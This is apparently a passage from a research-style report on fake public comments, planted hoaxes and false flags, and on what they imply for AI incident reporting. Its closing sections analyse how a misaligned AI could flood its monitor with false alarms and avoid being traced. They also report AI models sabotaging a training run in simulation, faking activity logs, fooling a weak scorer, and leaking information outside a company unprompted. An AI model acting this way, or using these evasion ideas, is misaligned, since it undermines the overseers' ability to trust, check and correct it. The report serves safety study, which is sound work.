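US federal agencies must consider public comments when they write regulations. A comment is usually an opinion rather than a warning, but the channel is about as open as the public side of California's portal. Officials may treat the number of comments on each side as a measure of public opinion, so a fake comment can mislead them even if it doesn't delay the review of genuine ones. A fake incident report usually can't do harm in this way.

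In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It had received a record of more than 22 million comments on the proposal. The New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

The FCC received fake comments on both sides of the net neutrality debate. An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. A 19-year-old student sent another 7.7 million in support of net neutrality, and investigators never found the source of a further 1.6 million, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

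The attorney general's office traced the industry's fake comments to lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. The lead generators had copied names from other sources, and one had used information from a data breach. Three of them agreed to pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the industry group had spent on the comments. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that the office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and that it concluded they had broken no law but had ignored warning signs.

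Intent is therefore hard to assign even after a full investigation. The broadband companies wanted a flood of comments but may not have known that the comments were fake, and the lead generators who faked them may have cared only about their fees. Next TV also reports that a planning document for the campaign referred to giving "cover" for the repeal, which suggests that the industry expected the FCC to go ahead anyway. The FCC had proposed the repeal itself, so the fakes probably did not change its decision, but they made the repeal look more popular and left the agency with a record in which only about one comment in five was genuine.

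The findings came out in May 2021, too late to affect the repeal. That month, Schneier on Security (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, said the scheme was caught because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce comments that seem genuine on a similar scale.

### The campaign against California's appliance rules

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules for furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric models and charged manufacturers for gas models sold beyond what the targets allowed. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

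Before the vote, more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertised an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. The district usually gets only a handful of comments on an item. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. The Los Angeles Times uncovered CiviClick's role through public records requests, and Government Technology republished the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

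#### Whether the senders were real

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the unusual volume made staff suspicious and that they found other warning signs. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Many messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. Neither sign proves fabrication, since a careless template could explain the misplaced thanks, and a platform that sends emails for real supporters might well use one address for all of them.

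Staff therefore wrote to 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether they knew about the messages. Only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a comment, and three said they knew nothing about it.

The three denials are good evidence that some of the emails were unauthorised, but they don't establish how many. Even if the five people who replied had been a random sample of all the senders, three denials would be consistent with a fabricated share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone who had never heard of the rules might be more likely to ignore the district's message, or more likely to answer it in alarm. At the response rate the district got, it would have to write to more than 3,400 people to hear from 100.

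It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company had not used its AI tools in this campaign. Clevinger had earlier described contacting more than half a million people in the company's database, so the 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%.

Later accounts often treat these open questions as settled. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI-generated comments, quotes a letter from associations of local governments. The letter says that a consultant used AI to generate the emails and that "many" of the people staff contacted were unaware of them. The consultant, Matt Klink, did hire CiviClick, but the "many" were three people. No formal investigation had begun by March 2026. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate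 AI Astroturf Campaign* reports that twenty-two state and local officials have called on the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to open one.

#### Whether the emails changed the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick's platform "made the ultimate difference", but Klink had an interest in taking credit. By Klink's own count, almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules.

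Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), written within days of the vote, does not mention the emails. It blames the rejection on a campaign by the gas utility SoCalGas and others that portrayed the rules as a ban on gas appliances. It also describes a letter from the region's US Attorney threatening to challenge any such ban in court. Two of the members who voted no objected to the burden of a mandate or preferred to leave the matter to the market. Another, Carlos Rodriguez, spoke of constituents who were "ready to run him out of town".

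That last remark could reflect conversations with real voters, the emails, or both. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted for them, so a modest influence could have changed the result. The emails may have decided the outcome, but the other pressures were strong enough that the board could well have voted the same way without the emails.

### Other campaigns, and a counter that anyone could inflate

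People elsewhere have also said they knew nothing about comments sent in their names. In the San Francisco Bay Area, regulators received emails against air-quality rules through another firm, Speak4, and the San Francisco Chronicle found ten supposed senders who denied writing them. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and then learned that the constituents had not sent them. Takemura reports that CiviClick also helped produce that campaign.

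In August 2026, Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments in favour of a federal proposal on retirement accounts. Some were in the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). This is firmer evidence of fakery than an unanswered email, because a dead person cannot have agreed to send a comment. But as in the other cases, finding some definite fakes does not show how many of the comments were fake.

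Repetitive wording does not prove that comments are fake. E&E News' *Inside the oil industry's efforts to sway regulatory comment periods* describes how industry and environmental groups have long drafted letters for thousands of members to sign. In Britain, a service called Objector uses AI to write objections to building projects for residents who do oppose them. Such comments can overload an agency without deceiving it about who sent them, much as accurate AI-assisted reports overloaded the curl project.

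Until September 2026, a commenter could exaggerate public interest in a proposed US regulation without sending a flood of comments. The government's comment site, regulations.gov, let senders state how many people a comment represented and added that number to the total it displayed. In a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised the total for one proposal from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules when the true number was about 164,000. The gap does not prove fraud, because a group submitting a petition could honestly have entered its number of signatures. The agency that runs the site has since removed that option.

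California has responded with two laws. According to a California State Assembly list of bills, the first, signed in July 2026, bans organisations that employ lobbyists from creating a false impression of public support or opposition, and from writing to state officials in someone's name without permission. The second, SB 1159, became law on September 30. It bans anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a person submitted information to a government agency, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

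SB 1159 seems broad enough to cover AI-written incident reports sent to Cal OES in the names of people who never sent them. It would not cover false reports that people submit in their own names, or fakes made without AI. CiviClick says its emails were made without AI. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, arguing that officials could not reliably tell whether AI had written a comment without intruding on the sender's privacy, and might dismiss real people as machines.

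### Which floods worked

| Case | Intent | Effect | What exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC tips | Unknown | Distorted statistics, no measured delay | Thousands of tips from the same two people |
| Net neutrality comments | Deliberate fakes, though their funders may not have known | Probably none on the decision | Crude fakes, then a long investigation |
| California appliance emails | A deliberate campaign, but unclear how many emails were fake | Possibly decisive in a close vote | Unusual volume, then checks with supposed senders |

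Of the three cases, the appliance emails are the most likely to have changed an outcome. The SEC tips may have only taken up staff time, and perhaps little of it. None of the three led the recipient to close its channel, unlike the reports to curl, which were mostly well-meant.

The SEC tips and the appliance emails were exposed partly because there were so many of them. Smaller or better-disguised floods are less likely to become known, so these cases may be a poor guide to how easily recipients detect floods. Noticing a flood is also much easier than sorting the genuine messages from the fake ones. The air district knew within months that something was odd about its 20,000 emails, but by the following spring it still could not say which were genuine.

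Unusual volume may be a less useful sign of an attack on AI incident channels. A serious failure in a widely used model could prompt hundreds of honest reports in a day, many describing the same behaviour in similar words. A small office would be overwhelmed whether the reports were honest or fabricated. If it treated every surge as an attack, it could dismiss reports of a real emergency.

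## Can a few planted fakes discredit true reports?

A few planted fakes can discredit true reports, but only if the recipient believes the fakes. Someone gives a newspaper, a research group or a reporting office a false story good enough to pass its checks. The organization publishes the story or acts on it, and then the truth comes out. People who hear about the mistake may begin to doubt everything else from that organization, including true reports. A flood of false reports does its harm through volume, which takes up much more review time and often makes the flood easy to detect.

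Whoever planted the fake already has proof that it is false and can choose when to reveal it, whereas an honest mistake comes out only when somebody happens to check. The plan can still fail, because the recipient may well catch the fake first, or people may treat accepting it as a one-off mistake.

### What three fakes cost a source

Suppose a small group investigates AI incidents and has published ten findings, eight of which proved right. People who judge the group by its record will give its next finding an 80% chance of being right. The group then publishes three incidents that publicly turn out to be fabricated. Its record is now 8 right out of 13, so they will now give its next finding a chance of about 62%.

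| What happens | Right | Cases | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fakes | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| The group publishes three fakes | 8 | 13 | 62% |
| The group catches them and nobody counts them | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| The group catches them and gets credit for doing so | 11 | 13 | 85% |
| A group with a longer record publishes three fakes | 80 | 103 | 78% |

With the same three fakes, the group with the longer record drops only two percentage points. New channels, such as the state portals for AI incidents, are therefore easier to discredit than old ones. Recovery is also slow, since the small group would need twelve correct findings in a row to get back to 80%.

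The example assumes that people learn of every error, give every case equal weight and expect the future to resemble the past. They may instead remember a hoax much better than a routine mistake. If they counted each fake as three ordinary errors, they would put the group's reliability at 42%. The example also assumes that people apply one figure to everything the group publishes. If the group still judges honest reports as well as before and has fixed the weakness that let the fakes in, 80% remains the right figure for its next finding, and anyone who uses 62% is too sceptical. If the same trick could fool it again, the lower figure may be fair.

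### A false accuser at the Washington Post

On November 9, 2017, the Washington Post reported allegations that Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for a US Senate seat in Alabama, had initiated a sexual encounter with a 14-year-old girl. Moore denied doing anything improper. Early the next morning, the reporter Beth Reinhard received an email from someone who hinted at knowing more. The sender later gave her name as Jaime Phillips and said that Moore had made her pregnant when she was 15 and talked her into an abortion.

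The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Woman approached Washington Post with false tale about Roy Moore* (2017) reprints the Post's account of what followed. Reinhard told Phillips that the paper would have to check her claims and asked for documents. Phillips had said she worked for a mortgage company in New York State, but the company told Reinhard that nobody by that name worked there. Phillips had also said she lived in Alabama for only one summer as a teenager, yet her mobile number had an Alabama area code.

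Alice Crites, a researcher at the Post, then found a fundraising page on which a Jaime Phillips announced a move to New York for a job in "the conservative media movement". The name is fairly common, but one of the page's two donations came from a person with the same name as Phillips's daughter. A second reporter, Stephanie McCrummen, confronted Phillips with a printout of the page while colleagues filmed. Phillips said that the job, at a news site called the Daily Caller, had fallen through, and named her interviewer. The site's executive editor said that no such person worked there.

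The following Monday, reporters saw Phillips walk into the offices of Project Veritas, a group that uses false identities and hidden cameras against news organisations. The Post never published her accusation and instead reported the deception. It included remarks Phillips had made off the record, because it held that a promise obtained in bad faith was not binding.

Martin Baron, the Post's executive editor, said Project Veritas clearly meant to publicise the conversation if the Post fell for the trap. The group's founder declined to say whether Phillips worked for it, so the plan is an inference, though a strong one. Phillips had repeatedly pressed the reporters to promise her story would cost Moore the election, and a recorded answer could have embarrassed the paper even if it printed nothing. If it had printed the accusation, Moore's supporters could have used the hoax against the women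 who had accused him earlier. The operation began before the Moore story, as Phillips had been joining networking groups for journalists and others since July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Endeavor to infiltrate Washington Post dates back months* (2017).

The Post's checks required only phone calls, a web search and public records. But they involved at least two reporters, a researcher and a video crew over the two and a half weeks between the first email and the published story. A small office that receives AI incident reports could not do this often. The checks worked partly because Phillips had given her real name and a supposed employer. An anonymous report gives a reviewer much less to look up.

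### Altered documents among real ones

A fake can discredit true reports even if no one exposes it. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, examines documents stolen from David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Russian government. Citizen Lab uses the term "tainted leaks" for false information planted in a larger set of genuine stolen material.

In October 2016, Satter typed his password into a fake Google sign-in page. About two weeks later, CyberBerkut, which calls itself a group of pro-Russian hacktivists, posted some of his files online. Several showed no sign of tampering, but someone had extensively rewritten another, a report on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, which is a broadcaster funded by the US government. The original listed 14 articles from the project, while the posted version listed 24. Almost all the additions were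 real articles from other publications, mostly about corruption among people close to Vladimir Putin. The forgers also cut references to Radio Liberty, so Satter appeared to be paying for critical stories across the Russian press.

Russian state media presented the document as evidence of an American plot to start a revolution. Other outlets claimed that Satter had commissioned the articles of Alexei Navalny, the opposition politician and anti-corruption campaigner. This claim could discredit the articles even if they were true, as long as readers believed that a foreign paymaster was behind them. The forgers would therefore have wanted the forgery to stay undetected. The sting against the Post, by contrast, would have worked only if people first believed the fake and then found out it was false.

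Citizen Lab could identify the changes because Satter supplied the original. It found similar changes in documents stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation. CyberBerkut had released versions altered to show the foundations funding Navalny's organisation, but another website later published the same documents unaltered, and the magazine Foreign Policy noticed the differences. In one budget, the forgers had mistakenly put a sum of money in the column for the approval date. Citizen Lab found strong circumstantial evidence that the Russian government sponsored the operation, but no conclusive proof.

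Navalny could not have made that comparison himself, because the originals belonged to other people. The owner of a stolen document may be unable or unwilling to release it, especially if it is sensitive. This would be a problem for leaks about AI safety, too. If someone altered one page in a set of genuine internal documents, only the company's staff might have the originals, and the company might be glad to see the whole set discredited.

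The 2017 French presidential election shows how the subject of a leak can benefit from fakes in it. Shortly before the vote, someone released documents stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The campaign quickly said that some were fake, and its staff later said they had probably planted some of the fakes themselves to waste the intruders' time. Citizen Lab suggests that the warning may have made journalists less eager to report anything from the leak, including what was true. But France's electoral authority had also advised the media not to pass on the documents, warning of possible legal consequences, so nobody can say how much of the journalists' restraint was due to doubt about the documents.

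### A forged fingerprint in the Olympic malware

A false flag is an act made to look like someone else's. On February 9, 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. Researchers called the software Olympic Destroyer and within days found traces in it that pointed to hackers in several countries.

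Many of these clues were weak. Cisco Talos, the security research team at the network company Cisco, reviewed them later that month. One security firm had found that 18.5% of the code matched a tool used by a Chinese group, but that tool was based on a free program that anyone can download. The malware also looked for a file with a name similar to file names used in an earlier bank theft by Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean. Those names had already appeared in published research, so anyone could have copied them. Microsoft's security team announced that the malware contained a known method of attack, then withdrew the claim a couple of days later.

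The best clue looked like proof of a link to Lazarus. According to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, the Russian security company's software compared part of the malware with the company's whole collection of files and found a 100% match with Lazarus and no match with anything else. The match was in the Rich header, a little-known record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a finished program. The header lists which tools built the program and how many pieces each contributed, so it can help identify the programmer's set-up.

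Kaspersky's researchers doubted the match because Lazarus normally protected its software with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas this malware used "123". North Korea also had little reason to attack a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending. The researchers therefore checked whether the header matched the program it was attached to, and found that someone had copied it from a Lazarus program. As Kaspersky explains in a second post, the header belonged to a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools. But the malware referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version was current, and it began with code that only the 2010 version produces.

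Another copy of the malware supported this conclusion. According to its timestamp, it was built nearly two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang began, and its header appeared to be genuine. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

The forgery failed because the attackers changed one trace and left others that contradicted it. A fabricated AI log could have the same weakness, if reviewers have other records to compare it with. But to detect the forgery, Kaspersky needed access to an infected server and specialists who understood an undocumented file format. An investigator who relied on the automatic match would have confidently blamed North Korea.

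In October 2020, a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* notes that the charges are only accusations. According to press reports that CyberScoop describes, American officials had blamed the GRU within weeks of Olympic Destroyer and said that the agency had tried to implicate North Korea. The officials did not publish their evidence at the time, so outsiders had little to weigh against the false clues.

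The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, suggests that false flags can aim to weaken the public's confidence in any attribution, and with it the political will to respond. So the attackers may not have needed to fool intelligence services, which have sources other than the malware. Kaspersky also warned that the case could undermine trust in security research, but neither measured whether trust fell. Kaspersky had found the match by February 13 but held back from naming Lazarus because the match seemed too good to be true, so it had no claim of its own to withdraw.

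### The liar's dividend

Once people know that fakes exist, a guilty party can dismiss true evidence as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". Other people's fakes make the excuse plausible, so the liar does not have to plant any.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether the excuse works. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. None of the four was in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was fake. The researchers wrote two versions of this claim. One stressed that nobody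 can tell what is true any more, and the other accused political opponents of spreading lies.

Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table compares those who saw a false claim with those who saw no response. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Political psychologists consider an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

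| Form of the evidence | "Nobody can tell what is true" | "My opponents are lying" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, four studies combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

The effect on written scandals was large enough to matter in an election. In the first study, 44% of those who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim in response. Opposition also fell among supporters of the other party, though most of them still opposed the politician. Fact-checking could cancel the support gained from the false claim.

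In most comparisons, calling a video fake did not help. Schiff and colleagues had expected a smaller effect because people find video harder to fake than text. The one exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. But participants were also more familiar with deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) by then. The share who had never heard of them fell from 22% in the first study to 8% in the later one. AI has become much better at making video since then, so the protection that video gave in these experiments may have weakened.

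The false claims did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, although the researchers had predicted that they would. Only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no response trusted the media, and each participant saw only one or two false claims. Three studies found no significant change in whether people believed the scandal. A fourth, which asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, found that belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Some people may therefore have supported a politician more without changing their minds about what had happened.

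In the remaining study, the politician either claimed that the story was fake, simply denied it or apologised. Claiming that it was fake won more support than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over a simple denial was only 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. This leaves open whether calling a true story misinformation works any better than simply denying it. The experiments also did not compare people who had just seen a fake exposed with people who had not, so they cannot show that planting fakes makes later denials more convincing.

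Companies accused over an AI incident are in a somewhat similar position to these politicians. A written report with no evidence attached, which California's portal accepts, resembles the kind of scandal that participants were most willing to excuse. A reproducer should be harder to dismiss, since anyone with access to the model can run it. The comparison is imperfect because readers may trust a company more or less than a politician, and because regulators, unlike survey participants, can demand records.

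### Hoaxes about AI agents on Moltbook

In early 2026, it emerged that people had passed off their own writing as the work of AI agents. The episode was a rough test of whether hoaxes discredit genuine findings about AI. Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit and meant only for AI agents, opened on January 28. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents appeared to found a religion, declare humanity obsolete and invent a private language. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, was among those who shared them with amazement.

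Part of this was fake. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, checked three of the most popular screenshots. He linked two to people who were marketing apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist, according to *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026). MIT Technology Review reported that a human had written the post Karpathy shared, according to *Moltbook hype unravels* (Business Today, 2026). The site also had a security hole that let people post as any agent, and about 17,000 people controlled its supposed 1.5 million agents.

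It is harder to say how much of the rest was human work. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate this from the timing of posts. Most of the agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and repeated intervention by its owner should make them less even. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours would give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours would give more than 1.

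Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a result below 0.5, which Li counted as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% had one above 1, which he counted as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the viral phenomena, and none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent.

A security breach then took the site down for 44 hours and forced owners to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, as one would expect if people were operating them directly. This supports the method, but irregular timing does not prove that a person wrote a given post. The owner might only have told the agent to post something, or the agent's computer might have been unreliable. Agents with irregular timing were also no more likely than others to use promotional language or show the other signs of prompting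 that Li looked for. The results for the viral cases changed between versions of the study. In the version that Complex quotes, three of the six showed irregular timing and two had too little history to classify. The version of February 12 counted four as human-influenced and attributed one to the site's design.

It is therefore well established that people wrote or invented some of the most famous posts, and they probably influenced many others. Nobody has established what share of all the posts people wrote. Fortune (2026) quotes Stewart as saying that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics people had chosen.

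Some readers claimed much more than this evidence supports. One technology executive told followers that MIT Technology Review had confirmed that "posts on Moltbook were fake", without saying how many. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, said that everything about the site was hype. The Daily Dot described sceptics on social media who celebrated and asked whether it had all been fake, even though nobody could verify what share of the posts came from humans. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a broader argument from MIT Technology Review, that even the posts bots wrote were puppetry because people had set up and instructed the bots. That may be fair, but it is a different objection from saying that a human typed the words.

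These reactions show people generalising from a few fakes to a whole site, but they do not show that anyone came to doubt sound research on AI agents. Many of the doubters were already sceptical, and nobody appears to have surveyed the same people about AI behaviour before and after the exposure.

Researchers kept studying Moltbook. Li warned against dismissing the site as pure fabrication, since tens of thousands of agents really were reading and answering one another. *When Agents Talk* (June 2026) treats the risks on the site as real and describes how people got around its checks to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for agents. The exposure may have led some researchers to make more careful claims. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) states that it did not confirm that every account was non-human, and it limits its conclusions to text that looks as if an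 agent wrote it.

The hoaxes also didn't stop officials from taking the Hugging Face break-in seriously that summer. But two companies had confirmed the break-in and an outside group had investigated it, whereas many people had judged Moltbook by screenshots. People might have taken a true warning less seriously after February than before if it came as a screenshot from an unknown account.

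## Could a misaligned AI system discredit its own monitoring?

The Moltbook hoaxers were people pretending to be AI agents, but an AI system could produce false warnings itself. If a misaligned model raised enough false alarms, the staff overseeing it might stop trusting their monitor and later miss a real one. No documented case of this is known. But AI systems do make false reports by accident, and reviewers often cannot tell from the record of a model's work whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

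### Capability, opportunity and incentive

To discredit its own monitoring, a model must be able to produce false warnings that reviewers cannot dismiss at a glance, and current models very likely can. Chatbots wrote bug reports that took curl's maintainers hours to refute, and agents in the Hugging Face break-in faked parts of their own activity logs. Changing how much a developer trusts its monitor would be harder, because the model would have to keep its false alarms plausible for weeks without knowing how the staff interpreted them. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model could do that.

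A misaligned model has an opportunity to discredit its monitoring only if it can trigger or write alerts, the developer cannot reliably trace them to it, and checking them takes a lot of work. Few channels meet all three conditions. A monitor that watches a model's sessions normally attaches each alert to the session that caused it, so the developer can trace any alerts the model triggers. When a model reviews other models' work, the developer knows which model wrote each verdict but may have no other way to check whether it is right, especially if the developer uses an AI reviewer because people have no time to read the transcripts. A public reporting form is the easiest place to stay anonymous, but a false report there would damage trust in the form more than trust in the developer's own monitor.

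The most disputed point is whether a model would have an incentive to discredit its monitor. The argument for concern is that people respond to false alarms by raising the threshold, muting a rule or switching off a function, as most FireEye customers reportedly did with automatic deletion. Developers have a commercial reason to do the same, because a monitor that stops harmless work annoys paying customers. A model that wanted to do something forbidden could therefore gain from false alarms without having to evade the monitor, and every later copy of the model would face the weaker monitor too.

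However, a model with something to hide would usually do better to cause no alerts, since each one leaves a record and gives the developer a reason to investigate the model or withdraw it. The developer might also respond to false alarms by restricting the model rather than relaxing the monitor. The plan would also need many copies of the model to pursue the same aim, perhaps without any contact between them, because the copies that raise the alarms have their sessions stopped and the benefit goes to copies that run weeks later.

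This reply assumes that the model wants to avoid an investigation, which may not always be true. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run that it objected to. When a colleague caught it, the model reasoned that confessing would start a massive investigation and so stop the project. Although the confession was true and the project was fictional, the case suggests that a model could make a report to cause disruption. A model that mainly wanted to delay people or use up their time would have less reason to avoid an investigation.

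### Would false alarms give the system away?

The strength of the reply depends on how likely reviewers are to trace a false alarm to its source. Nobody has published a figure for this, so suppose each fabricated alert has an independent 1% chance of leading reviewers to the model. The chance that they trace at least one of n alerts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This passes 50% at 69 alerts, reaches about 87% at 200, and is practically 100% for the 4,000 alerts in the earlier example.

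Small operations get less protection from this. The chance is about 63% for the 100 reports that would overwhelm the small office described earlier, but only about 3% for three carefully planted fakes.

The 87% figure also depends heavily on each false alert having an independent chance of being traced. If the alerts share an origin and a disguise, reviewers who fail to trace one will probably fail to trace the others.

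| Assumption about 200 fabricated alerts | Chance that reviewers trace at least one |
| --- | --- |
| Each has its own 1% chance | 87% |
| They come in ten batches of 20, and reviewers trace a whole batch or none of it | 10% |
| Reviewers trace all 200 or none | 1% |
| Each has its own 1% chance if reviewed, but reviewers open only one in ten | 18% |
| Nobody investigates | 0% |

In the first three rows, reviewers trace two alerts on average. With correlated alerts, they usually trace none but occasionally trace a whole batch. Tracing a batch would be more informative than tracing a single alert, because it would show the developer a pattern. But a model that took the risk would escape detection far more often.

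The last row may be closer to normal practice than it looks. A reviewer who closes an alert as a false positive knows that the warning was wrong, but not what caused it. In the example of the million sessions, the monitor already raises about 1,000 false alerts a day, so 200 more would lower its precision only from 0.9% to 0.7%. The staff would most likely conclude that the monitor was badly tuned, which would help the model. False alarms therefore expose a model only if somebody regularly investigates what caused at least a sample of them.

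If an investigation proves that a model fabricated a report, the consequences for the model could be much greater than for a person who did the same. All copies of a model share the same weights, so one proven fabrication is a reason to distrust every copy. That risk would be a strong deterrent, but only to a model that plans ahead and cares what happens to its other copies.

### AI systems that report other people's wrongdoing

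AI models have sometimes tried to report people unprompted. Anthropic placed models in fictional organisations, gave them routine work such as summarising documents, and put evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. It ran these tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the people around the model under test and another scores the conversation. Several models tried to disclose what they had found.

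Some of them did so even when the files made clear that the company's conduct hurt nobody. In one test the company was dumping unpolluted water at sea, and in another it was making sweets with sugar. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story rather than consistently trying to prevent harm. A report about the clean water would be low-quality rather than fabricated, because the model did not invent the dumping. An environmental regulator would still have to find out that the water was clean.

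Anthropic published average scores for whistleblowing but not the share of reports that were wrong, so the tests do not yield an error rate. Instructions that gave models broad freedom to act made reporting more likely. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, about 0.8, with this freedom. GPT-5 scored about 0.25 with it and less than 0.05 without it. Models were also less likely to report when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. A developer can therefore reduce unprompted reports by changing a model's instructions, but would lose some justified reports too.

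Newer models seem fairly reluctant to report concerns outside the organisation. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, an AI company was about to publish a misleading safety result, and its leaders told the model to drop the matter. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. Models sent confidential information outside the company without permission in 9 of the 260 runs, and no model did so more than three times. Because the concern was justified, the result measures willingness to report rather than the accuracy of reports. It is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for situations in which models misbehave.

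One accidental report came from an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model ran vending machines. The model drafted an urgent message to the FBI's Cyber Crimes Division about a lingering $2 charge, but the message was never sent.

It is unclear who would be responsible if a misaligned AI system discredited its own monitoring. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that EU law protects people who report wrongdoing, but that it is unsettled whether the law also protects someone who sets up an AI agent to do the reporting. It is also unsettled who is liable when such an agent wrongly shares information. A penalty for knowingly false reports might deter a person, but it is unclear whom to penalize when software makes the report without its owner's knowledge.

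### AI systems that report their own misconduct

Developers have also trained models to report on themselves. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that rewards culprits for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained from the offence.

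They expect models to be honest because honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a false denial fools the scoring model half the time. Confessing then earns more reward on average if the scoring model accepts an honest admission more than half the time. An admission is easy to check because it identifies a particular fault, while checking a denial requires looking for every fault the answer might contain.

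OpenAI tested this by training a model to write sentences of specified lengths, using a deliberately weak scorer that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the scorer by labelling its sentences with false word counts. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure.

Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Based on OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all answers, not just those that broke instructions. If half of the answers broke instructions, the model would have concealed or missed about 9% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most errors to genuine confusion, for example about ambiguous instructions.

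The opposite error would be a false report, where the model followed its instructions but confessed to breaking them. OpenAI's announcement does not give an overall rate for this error. In follow-up tests by Barak and colleagues, models that had done nothing wrong mostly either said so or did not bring up the misconduct, both before and after training, so rewarding confessions does not seem to have produced many false ones. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) similarly reports almost no false flags on harmless runs by agents trained to report their own misconduct as it happened.

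Even if "almost none" of a large service's harmless sessions lead to a false confession, the developer could still receive more false confessions than true ones. If 0.01% of the harmless sessions in the earlier example led to one, the developer would receive about 100 false confessions a day and at most ten true ones.

A false confession is also a poor way for a model to discredit its monitoring. The recipient knows which model wrote it and can often check it easily by comparing it with the model's answer. Omissions are a more serious weakness of confessions. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer everything in the confession form honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

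### False records in laboratories' incidents

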